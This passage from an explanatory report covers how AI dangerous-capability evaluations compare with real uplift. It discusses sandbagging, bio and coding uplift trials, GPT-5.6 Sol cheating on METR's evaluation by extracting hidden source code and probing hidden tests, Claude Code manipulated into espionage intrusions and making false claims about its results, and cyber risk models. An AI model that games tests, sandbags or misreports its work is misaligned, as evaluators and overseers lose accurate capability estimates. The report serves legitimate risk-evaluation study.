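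When a model acts on its own, evaluators may not know which tasks to train it on, and there may be no one who can demonstrate those tasks well. Failure on an untrained task is then weak evidence that the model can't do it, even if training brought out everything the model could do on other tasks. Redwood suggests supporting a conclusion that the model lacks an ability with separate evidence that it is not sandbagging, such as scores that follow the trend set by earlier models. This evidence is strongest for abilities that improve predictably from one model to the next.

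## Trials that compare test scores with what people achieve

Even when evaluators get a model's best performance, its users may get much less. A user has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and do whatever the model can't. Researchers have measured how much models help people in biology and software by comparing people with and without a model, often using models that had already scored very well on written or automatically marked tests.

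### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 322 questions on laboratory know-how mentioned earlier make up the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues released in 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each test question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, averaged 22%. In the original study, the best model did better than 94% of the experts, even on questions from their own specialisms. Newer models score higher. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's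 safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 57% for that model and 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Someone who has a 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 24% of the time. At 90% per statement, that rises to 59%. A model that is wrong about one statement in ten can therefore score about two and a half times as high as experts who are wrong about one in four.

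The VCT was still useful for comparing models in mid-2025, when Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had nearly reached the maximum score on two other well-known biology tests. But the VCT measures knowledge, which *Beam Model Technical Report* explicitly distinguishes from the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### Novices in a laboratory

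*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous topics. The researchers chose these models partly for their high VCT scores.

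The participants worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus, although none of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The models could outscore most virologists on written tests, but they did not visibly help novices complete the sequence.

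However, the trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the much lower rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

More people completed individual tasks, so those results are more informative. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, at 80% compared with 63%.

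After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the wide interval leaves open

At the low end of this interval, a model makes a novice about a quarter less likely to complete a task, perhaps because the novice wastes time on wrong answers. At the high end, it more than doubles the novice's chances. For the whole core sequence, the same analysis gives an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices complete the sequence with the internet alone, as in the trial, about 87 would complete it with a model, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 155.

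The analysis is fairly good evidence against a very large average effect, such as a tenfold increase, for these models and these users. But it can't distinguish no effect from a doubling, and that difference would matter to a government deciding how strictly to control a model.

The average effect can also be smaller than the effect on the people who matter most to the risk. Hong and colleagues found no sign that models helped some kinds of participant more than others, but they could check this only for cell culture, where enough people had succeeded. A real attacker would probably be more motivated than a paid volunteer and could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

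Extra time might have helped the model group more, because its members had generally got further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. With another month in the laboratory, some of the model group might have finished, or they might have got stuck at the same late steps as everyone else.

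The models' age also limits the result. For most of the trial, participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required analysing genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised biology models make far fewer such errors, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

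The participants also may not have got the most out of the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image. But the people who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the others. Skill at prompting may matter more than the amount of use. Heavy use may also be a sign that someone is struggling, which would hide any benefit. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models, and the researchers suggest giving more in future trials. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

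In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one project. So even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could carry out a whole project alone.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with tasks done entirely on a computer. They recruited 57 biology novices, 10 from subjects such as English and philosophy and 47 with a technical background and some programming experience. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. As in the laboratory trial, one condition allowed language models and the other allowed only the internet. Both trials used models of the same generation.

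The study's main result is that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so it is fairer to compare it with 3.4 than with 4.16.

Even this comparison exaggerates the difference, because a success rate of 55%, as in cell culture, cannot double, whereas a rate of 5% can rise many times over. Odds have no upper limit, and the odds of success in cell culture improved by a factor of about 1.8, still well below 4.16. So models probably did help novices less at the bench than on the computer, as in the invented example of written questions and hands-on steps, although the two studies also used different people and tasks.

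On the VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, compared with 22% for the experts. Novices with models also outscored the experts on two of the three other problem sets that had expert scores.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the problems to the models without any human involvement. This directly measures under-elicitation by users.

| Problem set | Novices with models | Models alone |
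|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

On the molecular biology questions, novices scored only about half of what they could have by copying a model's answers. Most (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, perhaps because beginners who overrule a model usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

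The comparison is inexact because participants had to choose a model beforehand, whereas researchers know which model is best at a problem set only after marking the answers. Novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but this exception is doubtful because a few of them had found questions from the exam posted in full online.

Access to models made no clear difference on one set of virology problems, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of using a model. Refusals by the models and a mistake in the instructions also affected the results. If the researchers are right about the paper, much of the help models give on such tasks comes from finding the right information, and an attacker who already has it would gain less.

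For written work, a high test score does not necessarily overstate what a novice can achieve, because he can match the model by giving it the whole problem and trusting its answer. More people may do this as they get used to models. Computer intrusion is increasingly similar, since a coding tool can now solve by itself the security challenges that RAND's chatbot users failed to solve. In a laboratory, however, a novice still has to do the physical work himself.

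### Planning trials

Anthropic has tested whether its models help people plan a biological attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists only Anthropic as having run such a trial. For Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the assisted participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps. Anthropic says it used the internet as the comparison because it is the alternative people can most easily get.

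Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors in their plans, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the models themselves made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. In 2024, RAND found that the models of that time made no measurable difference to the risk of a biological attack. Better models are a likely reason for the change, although the studies also used different methods.

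Groups this small can reliably detect only large effects. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and each group has nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 20 points either way. If a model raised scores by 10 points, the difference would usually not be statistically significant.

Anthropic ran two newer trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, participants who wrote protocols with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Another outside summary, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6 errors for people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophe trial, the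 judges found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

People using Opus 4.6 made more errors than people using Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 is newer. This may be chance, in which case the trial is not precise enough to rank similar models. The difference between using any of these models and using the internet alone is much larger.

A drop in the average number of critical errors can matter even when nobody succeeds, because one critical error is enough to ruin a protocol. If errors were scattered at random, an average of 11.6 per protocol would leave about one protocol in 110,000 without any, while an average of 4.3 would leave one in 74. Real errors are not random, since some people are more careful than others, but the example shows how a small trial could record no successful protocols in either group even though one group had a much higher chance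 of producing one.

These results are out of date because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a more recent model. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urges the company to expand its evaluations with human participants.

### Whether hands-on skill is still a barrier

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a biological weapon requires a lot of it, a model that can only describe the work offers limited help.

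*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that access to information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm, because someone must also physically make and release a dangerous agent. Some of Hong and colleagues' findings support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. Over the eight weeks, the model group also became less convinced that the models were helping.

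Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that experts overstate this barrier. They discuss Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training but used information from the internet to build the bomb he set off in 2011. He had to choose between methods, adapt them to the materials he could get, and work out why things went wrong. Brent and McKelvey consider this work more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses.

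They also break technical work down into elements that a model can describe in words, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user.

Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult practical work. It gives no success rate, because people who try and fail rarely become case studies. He also did it without a language model. If people like him can already learn the hands-on skills from the internet alone, the need for those skills offers less protection than experts assumed, but a model would also help them less. Checking a model's guidance for accuracy shows what the model can explain, but only a trial can show whether a novice can follow the guidance.

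Hong and colleagues' trial also gives some support to Brent and McKelvey. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Assembling DNA was one of the tasks that held people back, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. A better model could correct these errors of knowledge without users gaining any hands-on skill. The trial therefore shows that novices rarely finished, but not that a lack of hands-on skill was the main reason.

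Part of the dispute is about what "tacit" means. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on the RAND paper, points out that knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words. By that definition, the barrier shrinks whenever a model learns to explain something that only a teacher could show before, for example by looking at a photograph and saying what is wrong. According to the essay, it is more important to find out what a person can do at the bench.

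In an earlier version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey also objected that existing tests overlook the help a model gives to people who are already skilled. A laboratory trial with novices cannot measure that help. A model might help trained biologists more than it helped these participants, because biologists already have the hands-on skills and are better at asking precise questions and noticing wrong answers. It might also help them less, if they already know most of what it can tell them.

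### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare automatic scores with the judgement of the people who would use the code. This matters for risk because AI companies test whether a model could take over AI research, much of which is programming.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the project developers' own tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. Researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use, including the four that had passed. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting. The pass rate did not measure the work needed to fix these problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, compared with an average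 of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a popular test made from 500 real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

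Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also showed them changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so that a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with automatic scoring. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

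METR leaves open whether the models could have done better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. Part of the difference is therefore ordinary under-elicitation, which shows up only under a stricter standard.

Many of the rejections would not matter to an attacker. Maintainers turned down some changes because the code was untidy or did not follow the project's conventions, but untidy code can still steal data. They rejected others because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else, and these faults would matter to anyone. Someone estimating misuse risk should deduct points only for the second kind of fault, so deducting the full 24 points would be too much.

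Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject others that work just as well. METR asked maintainers to review a small sample of failed changes and found that tests had rejected valid code for only one of 27 problems. The rate may be higher elsewhere, because the study covered only three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified.

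### Developers with and without AI

METR has also measured how much AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so most people had expected AI to save time.

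METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. AI now reduced the time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real benefit is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

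Developers were most likely to leave out tasks that they expected to be much quicker with AI. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks of this kind, compared with 6% overall. The difference gives an idea of how much the missing tasks could matter.

Future trials of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem, because people used to working with AI may refuse to join a group that can't use it. Hong and colleagues avoided part of the problem by setting the tasks themselves, so participants could not withhold the ones best suited to AI. METR is considering fixed tasks for its future trials.

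### When the scoring rule changes the result

A score can also change a lot when the model, the tasks and the runs all stay the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn what was in the hidden tests.

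METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, depending on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual scoring rule. It was far ahead of both if cheating counts as success.

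Counting a run with cheating as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving these runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon, so the middle estimate has a very wide interval.

The right scoring rule depends on the harm that evaluators are worried about. If the question is whether a model could replace AI researchers, tricking the scoring program should count as a failure, because the model has not done the research it was asked to do. In a computer security test, however, a model's ability to get files it was not supposed to see may be exactly what evaluators want to measure, and scoring it as a failure would lead them to underestimate the danger.

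METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

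## Records of real misuse and the risk estimates built on them

Attackers choose their own tasks, whereas volunteers in a trial work on tasks that researchers have chosen. AI companies and security firms keep records of what some attackers have tried, and evaluators can use these records to estimate the threat distribution, P in the earlier notation, instead of guessing it. To estimate harm, evaluators also need to know how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much damage a successful attack does.

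### Choosing tests from recorded attacks

Google DeepMind built a set of security tests from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, as described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had catalogued the attempts. The data included the use of Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries.

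Many of the requests were mundane and looked more like help-desk questions than capture-the-flag exercises. Attackers asked about publicly known software flaws, wanted encryption added to malware they already had, or needed a more persuasive fraudulent email. Others asked for routine commands for managing a company's user accounts, or for help finding sensitive documents in a large store of files.

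The researchers sorted the requests by the seven stages of a standard cyberattack model, from gathering information about the target to stealing or destroying data. They combined these requests with records of past incidents and chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, injecting commands into a database, exploiting unknown flaws and planting malicious scripts in web pages. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion requires a prediction, so the selection isn't based only on the records.

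Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI will make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. To identify these stages, they asked ten attack specialists at Google what it would cost to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Equifax data breach, both in 2017. The specialists estimated the working days and direct spending for each stage, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

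| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the malware | 2 | 3% |

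If a model prepared the malware for free, the average attack would cost about 36% less, and an attacker with a fixed budget could launch roughly 1.6 times as many. Free installation would save only 3%. A test of malware preparation is therefore much more useful for estimating the cost of attacks than a test of installation.

However, a stage that costs little can still stop a novice. The bottleneck tests described earlier target a skill that an attacker needs, whereas this survey measures what each stage costs someone who already has the skills. The survey therefore applies better to a funded group than to an amateur. The researchers also picked attacks for their exceptional impact, so the survey leaves out the money that attackers spend on failed attempts.

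The tests were 50 unpublished exercises from the security company Pattern Labs. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including four of the 28 medium exercises and one of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the exercises on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The ranking is rough because the categories are small: the percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. Even so, the model did best at avoiding detection, which most security tests neglect.

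Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that the model they tested could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They tried two scaffolds but allowed only 30 commands per exercise, whereas Irregular later allowed 1,000 turns. Choosing tasks from attack records reduces the task mismatch, but a limit as low as 30 commands can leave a large elicitation mismatch, especially on exercises with many steps.

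### Whether attackers adopt what works

A model may be good at a task that attackers have little reason to give it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (Cisco, 2025) point out that risk assessment normally covers how often a hazard leads to an attack and how bad the consequences are, and that a capability score is only part of the evidence on frequency. They add four questions about adoption: whether a model cuts the cost of existing attacks, lets attackers reach many victims at once, is easy to use, and helps them get past defences. To judge the consequences, they ask who would adopt the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't have attacked before.

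Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and several studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a steady rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web domains. If closing one domain service can cause such a drop, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited attackers.

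Tests that reward fluent, convincing emails may measure a skill that some scammers don't want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, because anyone who still replies is likely to be an easy victim.

The phishing counts are fairly weak evidence, though, because they don't show who wrote the emails or how many people fell for them. Losses could rise while the number of attacks stays the same. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that attackers may just be slow to adopt the technology. They draw a more general warning from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Thousands of papers have studied them since 2013, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the most-studied technique to cause harm in a working system.

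They applied their own approach to attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant. They wrote 100 technical questions based on common attack techniques and phrased them neutrally, as an attacker might. One question asked how to search part of a Linux system for stored passwords and keys. A program checked each answer for expected phrases or ran the code it contained. For comparison, they also sent blunt requests from an existing test, HarmBench, and versions of their questions that stated the malicious aim.

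| Model | Complied with HarmBench's blunt requests | Complied when the aim was stated | Complied with neutral wording | Answered neutral questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models almost never refused requests with realistic wording, so an evaluator who used only the blunt requests would have wrongly concluded that they usually refuse to help attackers. Part of the reason is that an honest administrator might ask many of the same neutral questions, so refusal training can't do much about them.

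Although the models complied about 90% of the time and two of them were right about half the time, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. A chatbot sped up techniques that attackers already knew, and using it well took technical knowledge, so it brought in few new attackers. The rating is reasonable for early 2025, but the method has no rule for weighing the factors, so someone else could rate the same results differently with the same method.

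The judgement also depended on conditions that have since changed. In February 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda observed that AI agents often needed custom scaffolds and great skill to build, and they expected wider adoption if that changed. RAND's cheap successes with Claude Code suggest that it had changed for at least some attacks by early 2026. A rating based on adoption can become outdated even if the capability test behind it stays the same.

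### A state-sponsored espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed on its service in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press article, the group manipulated Claude Code into doing 80–90% of the intrusion work, from exploring the targets to collecting data for removal. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

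If people still had to do 10–20% of the work and their time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. The actual increase may be smaller, since the work left to people may be the slowest part. The estimate also doesn't measure whether each intrusion was more likely to succeed.

Some of the intrusions succeeded, but the model's output also included false claims about its results, which an operator would have had to check. Outside specialists doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The estimate of how much of the work was automated comes from Anthropic's investigation of the misuse of its own product, not from an independent measurement.

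The campaign broadly fits what tests had already suggested. Anthropic says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had expected this to continue. The company was struck by how quickly attackers had used those capabilities at scale. Rodriguez and colleagues had also predicted more speed and scale, although they had tested a different and weaker model. The tests did not show when such a campaign would happen or how much of the work a model would do.

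The case also weakens Barnett and Thiergart's suggestion that a state might prefer its own specialists. At least one state-sponsored group chose to use a commercial model, even though the model's developer could monitor the group and cut off its access.

Models under test also reached live systems in several incidents in 2026. These incidents show that skills measured in tests can work on real targets, but they don't show what human attackers would achieve, because the evaluators supplied the computing power, the tools and often a model without its usual safeguards.

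### Which attacks leave a record

Records of misuse contain only the cases that someone detected. Suppose attackers make 900 crude attempts and 100 skilled ones, and a developer detects half of the crude attempts but only 5% of the skilled ones. Its records will contain 450 crude attempts and five skilled ones. Skilled attempts make up 10% of all attempts but about 1% of the recorded ones, so evaluators who used the same proportions in their tests would include very few skilled attempts.

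Developers see only what happens on their own services. If an attacker downloads an open model and runs it on his own computer, the developer has no record of what he does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect more attackers to do this as open models catch up, because the safeguards on open models are easier to remove. They recommend bringing in independent security analysts, who can study attacks from the victim's side whichever model the attacker used.

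Safeguards also affect what the record contains. If a model refuses requests for complete malware, attackers will go elsewhere or split the job into small, harmless-looking questions, and the record will contain many of these. Banning accounts cuts cases short, so nobody learns how far the attacker would have got. A record made under strong safeguards predicts attempts on a guarded service reasonably well, but it poorly predicts what people would do with the same model if its weights leaked.

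Past attackers also had weaker models. Someone who knows that a chatbot can't run an intrusion won't ask it to, so the absence of such requests in an old record is weak evidence of low demand. As models improve, attackers move to the tasks where the models help. This is the dependence of P on s described earlier. Much of the evidence behind the DeepMind tests came from a period when attackers mostly used AI for advice, but within months a group was using it to carry out most of an intrusion.

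Even a simple count of cases is hard to interpret. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labels for attacker groups under Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* and only one under the report on the espionage campaign from ten months earlier. The later report surveys many cases while the earlier one describes a single campaign, and Anthropic may also have become better at finding misuse, so these counts do not show that misuse rose 37-fold.

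These biases matter more when evaluators use the records to rule out a harm than when they use them to confirm one. One well-documented attack is enough to confirm a harm, but an attack method may be missing from the records because nobody has noticed it. Evaluators can use the records to check that their tests cover every common kind of attack, then add tasks that models have only recently become able to do.

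### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to quantify the adoption and impact that capability tests leave out. An early study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used experts' judgements to link scores on Cybench, a set of security exercises, to a single probability in a risk model. SaferAI described this study as a preliminary demonstration. It then set out a general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

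Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly loss from each kind of attack as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps that must all work, then estimate the probability of each step given that the previous ones succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability for the whole attack, without assuming that the steps are independent.

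The worked example is ransomware against small businesses. It assumes ten criminal groups of about ten people, with each group making 200 attacks a year without useful help from AI. An attack has nine steps, each with its own probability of success. For example, a group gets into the network 60% of the time and runs its own code there 50% of the time. The chance of completing all nine steps is 6.4%. Recovery costs the victim $650,000 on average. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. The expected loss is about $102 million a year.

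The next step is to estimate how these numbers change when attackers have an AI model with a given benchmark score. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They described a particular exercise to experts and asked them to estimate each factor in the risk model, supposing that attackers had an AI model able to solve that exercise and everything easier.

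The table gives the most likely values for models available in October 2025, when the best scores the researchers used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The researchers got the estimates in the AI column by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary security specialists. The totals in that column come from multiplying its rows, as for the baseline.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
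|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Running code there | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% |
| The other four steps together | 59% | 61% |
| **Whole attack succeeds** | **6.4%** | **11%** |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million |
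| **Expected loss per year** | **$102 million** | **About $258 million** |

The chance of success at any single step rises by at most about 11 percentage points, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises by about 70%. The number of attacks also rises by nearly 30%, and each successful attack does about 12% more damage. Together these changes multiply the expected loss by about 2.5. An evaluator who looked at only one step would see a modest improvement and could easily miss the combined effect.

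A single figure of $258 million is misleadingly precise. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, because the result can be far from the most likely value of the product. They instead drew 100,000 random combinations of values from the simulated experts' ranges. The most likely loss was then $103 million, with 90% of results between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. The most likely chance of a successful attack was 1.6%, with a range from 0.4% to 15%.

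### How far the experts agreed

For this one scenario, Murray and colleagues also approached 43 human experts, nine of whom accepted. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every factor at five levels of AI ability. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

Estimates of probabilities agreed fairly well, but estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, agreed much less. The disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable, partly because the number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. But capability tests also give the least information about these quantities.

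The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. The human experts' average lay above the middle half of their estimates, so a few extreme values account for much of it.

Some of the human answers were incoherent. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, as though he had overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should also report wider ranges if they take their colleagues seriously, but only some did this consistently, and others hardly did it at all.

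The simulated experts were inconsistent too, sometimes predicting less risk from a model that could solve a harder exercise, even though that model was assumed to be able to do everything the weaker one could. They also disagreed with one another less than people do. Because all five were versions of the same model, they may share its opinions, so their narrower range of estimates is not good evidence that the true value is well known.

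### What anyone has checked

The baseline is the most heavily checked part of the model. A security expert reviewed each scenario's baseline values, and the researchers compared the ransomware figures with outside data. The model implies that its ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all the estimated 3,000 people who carry out such attacks earned at the same rate, the total would be $600 million, which is reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This comparison supports the general size of the baseline, but it would not reveal errors that cancel out, such as too many attacks combined with too low a chance of success.

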